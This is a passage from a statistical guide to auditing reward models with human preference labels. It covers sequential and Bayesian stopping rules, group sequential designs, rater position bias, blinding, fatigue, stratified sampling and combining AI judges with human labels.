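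The auditor can use this bet only to fail a reward model. To pass one, the auditor runs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the error rate is at least 15%, and stops when that bet's wealth reaches 1/beta, or 5. For the cautious bettor, the second bet's wealth is 1 divided by the first's, so the audit ends when the likelihood ratio rises to 20 or falls to 0.2. By Wald's approximation, this takes about 131 labels if e is 10% and 173 if it is 15%, compared with 123 and 156 for boundaries of 16 and 0.21. The extra 8 or 17 labels give the auditor strict limits on both risks instead of approximate ones.

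A sequential test takes longer to detect an effect when the auditor doesn't know what effect size to bet on. Patra and Jha's test spread its bets over many effect sizes. It gave false alarms in about 2% of studies, below the permitted 5%, but it was slow to find a real effect. After 200 participants per group, it had detected the effect in 21% of studies, whereas a fixed test planned for that sample size would have detected it in 52%. By 1,000 per group, it had detected the effect in 92%. An audit has an advantage because e1 already specifies which error rate to bet on.

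### Confidence sequences and their extra width

An auditor who wants an estimate can use the same idea to build an interval. The auditor sets up a separate bet against every possible error rate and, after each label, keeps the rates whose bets haven't yet reached 20. This produces a 95% confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true error rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance.

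The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. Molitor and colleagues use a method with a setting that minimizes the sequence's width at a planned sample size. In large samples, its half-width at that size is about 3.04 standard errors, which is 55% wider than the 1.96 of an ordinary interval. Misjudging the sample size widens this gap only slightly. The sequence is 66% wider than an ordinary interval at a quarter of the planned size and 60% wider at four times the planned size. But the auditor has to choose the setting before seeing any labels.

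Because precision grows with the square root of n, an interval that is 55% wider needs 2.4 times as many labels to reach the same width. For a true error rate of 10%, an interval of 5 points on either side takes 139 perfect labels with a fixed plan and about 333 with a confidence sequence. If q is 75%, the fixed plan takes 1,291 labels and the confidence sequence about 3,100. A fixed plan therefore needs far fewer labels if the auditor knows from the start how precise the estimate must be and roughly what e is. Methods that also choose which pairs people label can reduce the extra labeling. On Chatbot Arena, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 labels to reach a precision that took the best competing sequence about 1,100.

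A confidence sequence is worth using when nobody can say in advance how long the audit will last. Molitor and colleagues describe stopping when the sequence excludes some value, when it is narrow enough, or when both are true. Requiring both avoids a common problem with early stopping. An audit that stops at the first sign of failure tends to end just after an unlucky run of errors, so it overstates the error rate on average. In the extreme case, Wald's test ends after 7 errors in a row and the observed error rate is 100%. The confidence sequence is still valid at that point, so the auditor should report it along with the verdict.

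Molitor and colleagues treat each respondent, rather than each answer, as one unit of evidence, because one person's answers are related. Most audits can't do this. If five raters do all the labelling, there are only five units, far too few for a method that relies on large samples. Such an audit can measure how often the reward model disagrees with those five people, but it provides little evidence about other raters.

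Separate sequences for each category also require more labels. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculated that combining the intervals from ten similar, equally common categories gives an overall interval at least √10, or about 3.2, times as wide as one calculated from the pooled labels. Reaching the same precision takes more than ten times as many labels. Separate intervals are useful if the auditor has to report on each category, but a single overall verdict should use the pooled labels.

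### The Bayesian argument that the stopping rule does not matter

A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates, and updates it with each label to get a posterior. On this view, the auditor can check the results after every label without correcting for repeated looks, because the posterior depends on the labels collected and not on the rule for stopping.

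An audit's verdict can depend on when the auditor planned to stop, even if the labels are the same. Suppose two auditors each have perfect labels for 20 pairs, the reward model is wrong on 3 of them, and both auditors want to rule out an error rate e of 30% or more at the 5% level. The first planned to check 20 pairs. If e were 30%, the chance of 3 errors or fewer would be 10.7%, so this auditor can't rule it out. The second planned to continue until the third error, which came on the 20th pair. If e were 30%, the chance of having to check at least 20 pairs would be 4.6%, so this auditor can rule it out.

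A Bayesian draws the same conclusion from both audits, because the posterior depends only on the prior and on how probable each error rate makes the observed labels, and the plan changes neither. This is the Stopping Rule Principle. With a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely, both auditors would put the probability that e is above 30% at 8.6%. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses the principle to justify optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute. The package stops an evaluation when the credible interval, the range that holds a stated share of the posterior, is narrow enough. It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking.

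Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials of a language model. The package would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An audit is unlikely to cut as large a share. The planned runs had many repeats to cut because they tested each of about 200 items ten times, and no target precision required 2,000 trials. An audit that collects one human label per pair has no repeats to drop. The reductions were also smallest, on average, for right-or-wrong scores, the kind most like audit labels.

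Frequentists accept the mathematics, but reply that it doesn't limit how often the auditor will be wrong. Suppose an auditor fails the model as soon as the posterior probability that e is above 10% reaches 95%. With a smooth prior and many labels, this is nearly the same as an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. If the auditor checks after every label and keeps collecting labels until the model fails, a reward model whose error rate is exactly 10% will eventually fail. The Bayesian can answer that a smooth prior gives an error rate of exactly 10% zero probability, and that the posterior probabilities are right when averaged over the prior. But being right on average doesn't protect a developer whose model is near the limit, and it holds only if the prior fairly describes real reward models.

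The two sides agree when each hypothesis specifies a single rate, such as 10% against 15%. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the labels than the other, is then the likelihood ratio of Wald's test. Stopping when it reaches 20 therefore limits false failures to 5% on either view. For more complex hypotheses, Patra and Jha report that this protection depends on the prior and can fail for some widely used default priors. They recommend simulating the error rates of a Bayesian design with early stopping before using it.

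Pilditch's simulations support that advice. For right-or-wrong scores with moderate variation between items, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples rather than a fault in the model, and says that the package is designed to give a narrow interval, not a given rate of coverage. A developer who must defend a pass-or-fail verdict needs to know the error rate, so Wald's test or a betting-based test is a better basis for the verdict.

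Stopping on width can also end an audit too early when errors are rare. With a uniform prior and no errors so far, a 97% credible interval becomes narrower than 5 points after 68 labels. If the true error rate were 2%, 68 labels would still contain no errors about a quarter of the time. Pilditch's package guards against the equivalent problem in capability tests by multiplying the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous mistakes would need a similar safeguard.

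### When labels arrive in batches

Checking after every label makes sense only if labels arrive one at a time. A labelling company may return several hundred at once, from raters working in parallel. According to ISO's inspection standard, sequential plans take much longer than fixed ones when each test is slow and many could run in parallel. They are worthwhile, according to the standard, only when checking an item is expensive compared with the cost of organising the inspection.

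Group sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, suit this situation. The auditor plans a small number of looks at the data and sets a threshold for each that is strict enough to keep the total false-positive risk at alpha. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look, about p < 0.029 for two looks at an overall 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's design is much stricter early on, with thresholds of about p < 0.005 halfway and p < 0.048 at the end. Pocock's design finds large problems sooner, but O'Brien and Fleming's keeps nearly all the power of a fixed test because its final threshold is almost the usual one.

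The 20-pair and 40-pair plans at the start of this section are easy to fix this way. Suppose the auditor checks the first 20 pairs, passes the reward model if it made 2 errors or fewer, and fails it if it made 6 or more. If it made 3 to 5 errors, the auditor collects 20 more pairs and fails the model if the total is 8 or more. Assuming perfect labels, the exact binomial risks compare as follows.

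| Plan for 10% against 30% | Alpha | Power | Average pairs if e = 10% | Average pairs if e = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look at 40 pairs | 4.2% | 94.5% | 40 | 40 |
| Two looks, at 20 and 40 pairs | 4.2% | 92.7% | 26 | 28 |

Raising the first limit from 5 errors to 6 and passing clear cases early lowers the risk from 6.7% to 4.2%. The audit then needs about a third fewer labels on average, loses less than 2 percentage points of power and never uses more than 40 pairs.

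These risks hold only if the looks follow the plan. If a batch arrives with 26 labels instead of 20, the auditor has to recalculate the limits for 26 before looking at the results. If a manager asks for an extra look halfway through a batch, the calculation no longer applies. A betting test allows unplanned looks, so an auditor who expects such requests should use one from the start. Switching to one after seeing the first batch would let the results influence the choice of test. For the same reason, ISO's standard forbids switching plans during an inspection.

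## Position bias, blinding and fatigue: studies of human raters

The calculations so far use a single rater accuracy, q, for the whole audit. Real raters may favour whichever response comes first, be swayed by a verdict they have seen, or become less accurate as the audit goes on. Any of these effects can change the disagreement rate D while the reward model's error rate e stays the same. Few published studies measure them in people comparing texts, and most of those studies are small, so an auditor should measure the effects during the audit instead of relying on a published figure.

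### Position bias in people

Position bias is the tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears, such as first or on the left. Most research on it is about language models that act as judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), automated judges picked whichever response came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in both orders on 4.2%.

Such figures don't apply to people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two language models' ratings of short scenarios with those of about 600 participants in an earlier experiment. Each scenario put either a man or a woman first. This order accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in the human ratings, which was not significant, but 12% and 27% of the variation in the two models' ratings. The participants rated scenarios rather than choosing between responses, so this is only indirect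 evidence about audits.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in ten Indian languages, tested human raters directly for position bias. Annotators saw two responses without the models' names and chose the first, the second or a tie. Each model appeared equally often in both positions. About 2,000 of the 21,690 comparisons were repeats with the order reversed, and on average the annotators' verdict stayed the same in more than 90% of them.

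This result limits how strong the bias could have been. If an annotator automatically picked the first response on 10% of pairs and was otherwise consistent, reversing the order would change about 10% of that annotator's verdicts. But the human verdict in *PARIKSHA* was normally the majority vote of three annotators, so two could outvote a third who made a mistake. If the repeats were scored that way, each annotator could have automatically picked the first response on almost 20% of pairs, and reversing the order would still have changed no more than 10% of the majority verdicts.

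Annotators leaned towards the second response in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for training reward models. Most tasks had at least three usable judgements, which the researchers combined into one. Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest averaged out to no preference. The researchers suggest that annotators may have favoured what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The same annotators' separate helpfulness scores also favoured Response 2, on 39.3% of tasks against 33.9%, but they gave those scores with both responses in view, so the scores don't show which explanation is right. Assigning the responses to the two slots at random would have ruled out the second explanation.

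An average can also hide a few raters with an extreme bias. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), 346 crowdworkers made 8,000 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read. The analysis flagged six workers as biased, four towards the left and two towards the right. Together they had supplied 1.4% of the labels. One of them had chosen left on all five of their pairs, but someone guessing at random would pick the same side all five times about once in 16 tries, so that worker may not have been biased. The bias was clearer in a task with images, where at least 13 workers chose left every time, one of them on 96 pairs.

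Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on about 3,200 pairs of translations for *FiRE*, a study of machine translation. They chose not to measure position bias in their annotators because people may remember a pair when they see it again in reverse order, which would influence the second answer. They did measure it in automated judges, which changed about a third of their verdicts on single criteria when the researchers reversed the order.

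Showing each pair in one order to some raters and in the other order to different raters solves the memory problem. A simpler method is to toss a coin to decide which response comes first. The better response is then equally likely to be in either position, so unbiased raters will pick the first response half of the time. Raters who reflexively pick the first response on 10% of pairs will choose it 55% of the time overall. Detecting that difference with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 783 labels, fewer than most audits with ordinary raters need anyway.

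Sensory scientists can also serve the same product twice, so that only position distinguishes the samples. In the potato chip tests described earlier, about 70% of consumers still stated a preference between samples that were meant to be identical. An audit that forces raters to choose between two equally good responses likewise produces a preference without a difference in quality, and this is when position can influence the choice most.

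### How position bias changes the result

Suppose that raters reflexively pick the first response on 10% of pairs and are 75% accurate on the rest. Suppose also that the auditor's file lists the reward model's choice first in every pair, as can easily happen when software writes the "chosen" response before the "rejected" one. The reflexive answers then always agree with the reward model. If e is 10%, D falls from 30% to 0.9 × 30% = 27%, and the usual correction gives

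(0.27 + 0.75 − 1) / (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.50 = 4%

The next table shows the error rate that the auditor would calculate under each arrangement, assuming a q of 75%.

| Where the reward model's choice appears | D if e = 10% | Calculated e | D if e = 15% | Calculated e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with unbiased raters | 30.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| Always first | 27.0% | 4.0% | 29.3% | 8.5% |
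| Always second | 37.0% | 24.0% | 39.3% | 28.5% |
| First in half of the pairs | 32.0% | 14.0% | 34.3% | 18.5% |

With its choice always first, a reward model at the rejectable rate of 15% would look better than one at the acceptable rate.

Counterbalancing, which puts the reward model's choice first in half of the pairs and second in the other half, turns the bias into noise. The reflexive answers then agree with the reward model half of the time, however good it is. They are also right half of the time, so the raters' overall accuracy is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50% = 72.5%. The last row is still wrong because the auditor assumed an accuracy of 75%. With 72.5%, the formula gives the correct error rates, 10% and 15%.

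The control pairs that measure q therefore need counterbalancing too. If the right answer always came first in the controls, all the reflexive answers would be correct and q would be measured as 77.5%. A true error rate of 10% would then be estimated as 17.3%.

Because of this noise, distinguishing 10% from 15% with a q of 72.5% takes about 2,690 pairs instead of 2,109, or 28% more. Auditors can measure the bias from the same labels. In this example, raters disagree with the reward model on 27% of pairs when its choice comes first and on 37% when it comes second, and the 10-point difference is the share of reflexive answers.

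The balance should hold within each rater's share of the work and within each category of prompt, as well as overall. Otherwise a rater who always picks the left response might see the reward model's choice on the left in most coding pairs, and the model would seem unusually good at code.

### The order term

Reflexive answers are one way to describe position bias. Statisticians more often use a term that Davidson and Beaver added to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. Let s(A) and s(B) be scores that describe how good the rater finds the two responses. The response shown first gets a bonus, b:

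P(A preferred, if A is shown first) = exp(s(A) + b) / [exp(s(A) + b) + exp(s(B))]

P(A preferred, if B is shown first) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B) + b)]

A positive b favours the first response and a negative b the second. With a b of 0.2, raters choose the first of two equal responses 55% of the time. If one response leads by a point, they prefer it 77% of the time when it comes first and 69% when it comes second. With a three-point lead, the figures are 96% and 94%. The order term therefore has its largest effect on closely matched pairs, while reflexive answers distort the results for both easy and hard pairs.

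This difference affects how many pairs a counterbalanced audit needs. Suppose raters would be 75% accurate without position bias, all pairs are equally hard, and b is 0.2. Raters are then right 78.6% of the time when the better response comes first and 71.1% when it comes second, averaging 74.8%. The counterbalanced audit needs about 2,150 pairs, only 2% more than with unbiased raters. Leaving out counterbalancing is still as harmful as before. If the reward model's choice always comes first, a 10% error rate appears to be 2.8%.

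Workers who choose left 96 times out of 96 clearly fit the reflexive description. The order term seems more plausible for careful raters, who may choose by position when they can't otherwise decide. In either case, the auditor should counterbalance positions.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, worked out when the data can separate the bonus from real differences in quality. They applied the model to more than 410,000 judgements by 21 automated judges, not to people, but the mathematics is the same. The simplest case is a pair that a judge sees in both orders. A loop of three comparisons also works. Suppose a rater compares A with B, B with C and C with A, and the first-named response comes first each time. The log-odds of preferring the first-named response (the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are

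s(A) − s(B) + b, s(B) − s(C) + b, and s(C) − s(A) + b

The scores cancel when added together, which leaves 3b. Without position bias, the total would be zero.

An audit that draws one pair per prompt has no such loops, because raters never compare responses to different prompts. If the better response always came first, an auditor could not tell from the labels whether raters favored the first position or the pairs were easy to judge. Randomizing the order solves this problem by making the first and second responses equal in quality on average.

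Cai and colleagues also warn that averaging the results from both orders does not exactly recover the preference without position bias. In the example above, the average is 74.8% instead of 75%. The difference is too small to matter in an audit when b is 0.2, but it grows with the bonus.

### Hiding the reward model's verdict

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. Psychologists have documented it in aviation and medicine, where the person usually has other duties and good reason to trust the machine. A rater comparing two chatbot responses is in a different position, so those experiments support hiding the reward model's verdict from raters, but they don't measure how much seeing it would change an audit.

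*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested whether the names of the competing models swayed automated judges, but left this test out of its human experiments on the assumption that names were unlikely to influence people. *PARIKSHA* hid the names, which is safer.

Even occasional deference to the reward model would bias an audit. Suppose raters see which response the model chose, adopt its choice on 10% of pairs, and are 75% accurate on the rest. Each adopted choice counts as agreement, so the disagreement rate D falls to 90% of what it should be. The audit would then estimate a 15% error rate as 8.5%, the same as if the model's choice had always come first. Counterbalancing doesn't help, because raters defer to the model's choice wherever it appears.

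Measuring the raters' accuracy may not reveal the problem either. With an e of 10%, deferring raters are right on 77.5% of the pairs that the reward model gets right and 67.5% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is 76.5%, compared with 75% on their own. They have become worse at noticing the reward model's errors, but a manager who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that showing the verdict helps. Correcting D with the new q gives an error rate of 6.6% instead of the true 10%.

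Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak safeguard, since Wu's raters readily justified choices they hadn't made. But that experiment didn't test whether raters defer to a machine.

An auditor can measure how far raters defer to the reward model by showing them invented verdicts. In each pair, the auditor marks one response, chosen by coin toss, as the model's preference. Raters who ignore the mark will pick the marked response half of the time, and raters who adopt it on 10% of pairs will pick it 55% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 620 labels, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. Showing the reward model's real verdict to one group and hiding it from another would take about 2,500 labels per group to detect the same deference at an error rate of 15%. The auditor should tell raters afterwards that the marks were random, and should not count any of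 these labels towards the audit.

Blinding can fail because of unintended cues, such as a file name that contains the word "chosen" or software that sorts responses by score. The auditor should also keep raters from seeing one another's labels, because seeing them would make the raters' mistakes less independent.

### Evidence that raters tire

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students who were native Setswana speakers labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in a short training round and seven batches of about 500. They worked separately over about ten weeks, and the software recorded the time of every label.

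Agreement fell sharply, from a kappa of 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Kappa is 0 for random labelling and 100 for perfect agreement. The steepest fall, from 82 to 64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. If kappa's correction for chance counted all five available labels, two students chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mainly because of two students. The researchers interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But even a perfectly careful annotator would produce an average run of about 1.6 by chance if the tweets came in random order with the label shares of the finished dataset. A later batch with more neutral tweets would also lengthen the runs without anyone being tired.

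Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped, and students were no faster on tweets they disagreed about. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 98 when they all did so within a minute and 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a similar context and energy level. But the annotators were also more tired in later batches, which had longer gaps, and the steepest drop came in the same weeks as the students' coursework deadlines. People who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together and talking, even if the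 software hides their labels from one another. The study observed one group of three people and didn't assign their schedules at random, so it can't separate these causes.

The paper shows that an average can hide a decline. Kappa over the whole dataset was 76, which researchers conventionally call excellent, but batch-level kappa had been far lower since the fifth batch. The paper also cites an earlier sentiment dataset in which agreement fell from batch to batch in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá.

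Two other papers report figures for fatigue that auditors should treat with caution. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, state in their conclusion, without data, that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Their ten participants labelled chatbot conversations for two blocks of 25 minutes each, so none spent a full hour labelling. All ten completed more labels in the second block than in the first, which suggests they were still learning the task.

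*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) is closer to an audit because its annotators compared pairs of responses. With an ordinary two-way choice, annotation quality fell by 0.08 per hour. If that meant a drop of 8 percentage points in q, raters would go from 80% to 70% in an hour and a quarter. But Du doesn't define the quality measure, and each labelling method had only five annotators. When they judged some pairs again a week later, they made the same choice 73% of the time. The changed choices may reflect shifting standards and uncertainty as much as fatigue.

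Laboratory studies of vigilance support the general idea. People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as a session goes on, often within the first half hour. Raters have something to read and decide on every pair, so the timing may be quite different for them.

### Effects of what came before

A rater's answer may also depend on the previous pairs, even without fatigue. Someone who has just read several poor responses may judge the next one generously. Comparing two responses to the same prompt should remove most of this effect, because the generosity applies to both. Raters could still have other habits, such as avoiding the same button three times in a row. If the order is random, these habits can't systematically favour the reward model, but they still lower q.

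*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested whether viewing order affected students who graded one another's projects. When a student had given several projects the same grade, the software asked the student to compare them in pairs. The researchers compared the results with 100 random shuffles and found that students did not significantly favour the projects they had seen first or last (p = 0.91 for projects seen last). This is mildly reassuring, although a high p-value doesn't rule out a small effect.

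### How fatigue misleads an audit

Suppose that raters' accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 70% during a session. The reward model's error rate is 10% throughout. The disagreement rate nevertheless rises from

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26% to 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 34%

D averages 30% over the whole session. An auditor who measured q only at the start would use 80% in the correction and get an error rate of 16.7%, or 23.3% from the end-of-session labels alone. Rater fatigue would therefore make a reward model fail an audit it should pass.

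Spreading the control pairs over the session fixes the estimate, because they then give an average q of 75% and the correction returns the true 10%. The auditor still loses information, since distinguishing 10% from 15% takes 2,109 pairs at 75% accuracy, compared with 1,353 at 80%.

A sequential test is especially vulnerable to drops in rater accuracy because it can stop during one. When accuracy q is at its assumed 80%, each label moves the likelihood ratio, on average, only slightly towards passing a good reward model. If accuracy falls to 70% and stays there, the ratio moves towards failing the model more than four times as fast. It then takes about 280 labels, on average, to go from 1 to the failure boundary of 16.

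Fatigue can also distort a comparison between two reward models. If raters check the old one in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the new one may look worse only because the raters are tired. Mixing pairs for both models in every session prevents this.

### Remedies and what each can detect

No single check catches every kind of lapse.

| Remedy | What it prevents or detects | What it misses |
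|---|---|---|
| Random order across raters and sessions | Stops hard pairs from piling up in tired hours, and exposes changes in the raters over time | Low accuracy that never changes |
| Control pairs throughout | A fall in q, and its size | Mistakes on pairs harder than the controls |
| Repeated pairs in the same order | Guessing and shifting standards | Stable biases, such as always choosing the left |
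| Repeated pairs in reverse order | Position bias as well as guessing | Mistakes that the rater repeats |
| Run-length checks | Pressing the same button again and again | Random clicking |
| Session limits | Fatigue, if the limit suits the task | Boredom or carelessness from the start |

Random order also keeps the reward model's expected error rate the same throughout the audit, so a trend in D that is too large to be chance must come from the raters. The auditor can check for a trend by comparing the first half of every session with the second half. If q drops from 80% to 70% in a single step at the midpoint, D rises by 8 points, and detecting that rise takes about 405 labels from each half, with a one-sided 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. An audit of 1,353 pairs has enough labels for this. If q instead declines steadily from 80% to 70%, D differs by only 4 points between the halves,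 and detecting the difference takes about 1,620 labels from each half.

Control pairs need fewer labels to detect the same sudden drop. About 231 controls in each half are enough, and the audit needs controls anyway.

Even experts don't always repeat their own choices. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting compared pairs of paintings. Each expert judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between. Individual experts made the same choice both times for 78.3% to 93.3% of the pairs. Chance may explain part of that range, since each expert repeated so few pairs. An expert who remembered a pair would also look more consistent than they were.

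When raters see a pair again, the two responses can be in the same order or reversed. A rater who always picks the left response agrees with themselves every time if the order stays the same and never if it is reversed, while one who flips a coin agrees half the time either way. Using both kinds of repeat therefore distinguishes position bias from random choice. Waiting several days to repeat a pair makes raters less likely to remember it, but then the repeats can't show what happens within a session.

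Zhao and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, in which an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These made up at most 4.5% of the triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The check requires several responses to the same prompt, so an audit with one pair per prompt can't use it. Their software didn't accept an answer until ten seconds had passed, which stops raters from clicking straight through but doesn't ensure that they read the responses. The Setswana study gives little reason to use speed as a measure of quality.

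Counterbalancing gives run-length checks a clear standard. When the order of responses is random, an unbiased rater should choose the first one about half of the time, which gives an average run of two. Long runs still happen by chance. In 100 answers, there is about a 9% chance of a run of ten or more and a 2% chance of a run of twelve or more. A run of twelve is therefore a reason to look at that rater's control pairs, but it doesn't prove carelessness. In the Setswana data, the expected run length depended instead on how many tweets were really negative or neutral.

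The evidence is too weak to determine the best session length. An hour is a reasonable starting point, and the auditor can shorten it if accuracy on the control pairs falls before the hour is up. At two minutes per response, a rater compares 15 pairs an hour, so an audit of 1,353 pairs takes about 90 one-hour sessions, or 18 for each of five raters. Over that many sessions, a slow decline from week to week may matter more than tiredness within the hour, so the auditor should plot results by date as well as by time into the session.

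The audit plan should state beforehand what happens when a rater fails a check. The auditor might set a cutoff based only on control pairs and repeats, discard the whole session of any rater who misses it, and give that session's pairs to someone else. Dropping raters because they often disagree with the reward model would remove the evidence the audit is meant to collect.

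## Simulated audits on labelled data: which pairs to check and how many raters

Researchers use simulated audits to test audit methods because, in a real audit, nobody can look up the reward model's true error rate. They take a dataset that is already labelled, hide the labels, reveal a few as an audit would, and compare the estimate with the true value. Klie and colleagues tested acceptance sampling this way. Repeating the simulation thousands of times shows how far a method's estimates usually miss and how many labels it uses, so simulated audits are good for comparing ways of choosing pairs.

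The design leaves out most sources of human rater error. Fatigue and the order of the responses don't affect stored labels, and the simulation treats every label as correct, whether it came from an answer key or a person. The savings in these studies therefore apply to audits with nearly perfect raters, and some of the savings almost disappear when rater accuracy, q, is 75%.

### Sorting pairs by the gap between scores

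Before anyone labels a pair, the auditor already knows the reward model's two scores. A wide gap between them means the model is confident in its choice, and a narrow one means it is nearly undecided. Errors are usually more common where the gap is small. Stratified sampling makes use of this. The auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each stratum's error rate by its share of the population:

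estimated e = (share of stratum 1 × error rate in stratum 1) + (share of stratum 2 × error rate in stratum 2) + …

Stratifying by the gap can help even if the gap is a badly calibrated measure of confidence, provided it separates groups with different error rates. Choi and colleagues make this point about the confidence that language models report in their own answers. The estimate is still valid because the auditor samples at random within each stratum and uses the right weights.

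Suppose 70% of pairs have a wide gap and the reward model errs on 4% of them, while the other 30% have a narrow gap and an error rate of 24%. The overall error rate is then

0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 24% = 10%.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the population, here 70% and 30%. Neyman allocation also takes account of how much the labels vary within each stratum. The number of labels for a stratum is proportional to

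share of the population × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

which is 0.70 × 0.196 = 0.137 for the wide-gap pairs and 0.30 × 0.427 = 0.128 for the narrow-gap ones. They therefore get 52% and 48% of the labels. The next table shows how many labels it takes to estimate e to within about 5 percentage points on either side, with 95% confidence.

| How the auditor spreads the labels | Labels if raters are always right | Labels if q = 75% |
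|---|---|---|
| At random over all pairs | 139 | 1,291 |
| Proportional | 126 | 1,278 |
| Neyman | 109 | 1,276 |
| Equal numbers per stratum | 109 | 1,446 |

Neyman allocation saves about a fifth of the labels with perfect raters, but about 1% with ordinary raters. Ordinary raters disagree with the reward model on 27% of the wide-gap pairs and 37% of the narrow-gap ones, and most of this disagreement comes from rater mistakes, which are equally common in both strata. Stratifying is still worthwhile if raters are less accurate on the narrow-gap pairs, because the auditor can then correct each stratum with its own q.

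Equal allocation is nearly ideal in the first column and the worst choice in the second. It also did badly in a simulation by Choi and colleagues. GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and got 80.54% right. The researchers sorted the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and ran 5,000 simulated audits for each plan. With 200 labels, the estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error was 4.56 points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation.

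A simple random sample of 200 answers would have given a typical error of about 2.8 points by the usual formula. For the same error, proportional allocation would therefore have needed about a fifth fewer labels than simple random sampling, and equal allocation almost three times as many. Most answers fell into one or two bands, and equal allocation used most of its labels on the other bands.

The Neyman figure is a best case, because Choi and colleagues calculated the allocation from the true error rates, which an auditor doesn't have. They describe a practical version that begins with a pilot of ten labels per stratum. Adding half an error and half a correct answer to each pilot count keeps a stratum with no pilot errors from looking perfectly uniform. Ten correct answers then give a provisional error rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The remaining labels are allocated by the Neyman formula. The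 auditor can't just pool the two stages, because the pilot results affect how many labels come later. Instead, the auditor has to count the pilot items as known and use the second sample to estimate the rest of the stratum.

Proportional allocation is the sensible default for most audits. It needs no pilot, and in large samples it is never less precise than random sampling. A pilot makes more sense if the raters are experts and the strata have very different error rates.

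### Unequal chances and the weights that correct them

Checking only the narrow-gap pairs would miss the reward model's confident mistakes. In the example, even perfect labels on all the narrow-gap pairs would only show that the overall error rate is between 7.2% and 77.2%.

The auditor can still check some kinds of pair more often, as long as every pair has a known chance of selection above zero. Inverse-probability weighting then makes each labelled pair stand for 1/p pairs, where p was its chance of selection. Take 1,000 pairs with the error rates of the example, and suppose the auditor checks each wide-gap pair with a probability of 5% and each narrow-gap pair with a probability of 20%. On average this produces 35 wide-gap labels with 1.4 errors and 60 narrow-gap labels with 14.4 errors. The raw error rate is 16.6%, far too high. Counting each wide-gap error 20 times and each narrow-gap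 error 5 times gives

(1.4 × 20 + 14.4 × 5) / 1,000 = 10%.

The weights remove the bias but make errors on rarely selected pairs count more. A wide-gap error raises the estimate by 2 points, compared with 0.5 points for a narrow-gap error.

### Combining an AI judge with a few human labels

A language model can compare all the pairs in a population at little cost, but its verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to remove that bias. In an audit, the estimate is

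judge's rate on all pairs + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

where each rate is the share of pairs on which the judge or the human disagrees with the reward model. Suppose the judge disagrees with the reward model on 12.5% of 5,000 pairs. Raters label 100 of these pairs and disagree with the model on 12, while the judge disagrees on 15 of the same 100. The estimate is 12.5% + (12% − 15%) = 9.5%. The sample contained more suspicious pairs than the population as a whole, so the human rate of 12% was probably too high.

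This simple version can need more labels than ignoring the judge. Suppose e is 10% and the judge picks the wrong response on 10% of pairs, and the reward model is also wrong on half of those. The difference between the human label and the judge's verdict then varies more than the human label alone, so the estimate needs about 11% more labels. Multiplying both of the judge's rates by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen according to how closely its verdicts follow the human labels, fixes this. With a very large pool of pairs and the best weight, the share of labels saved is R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

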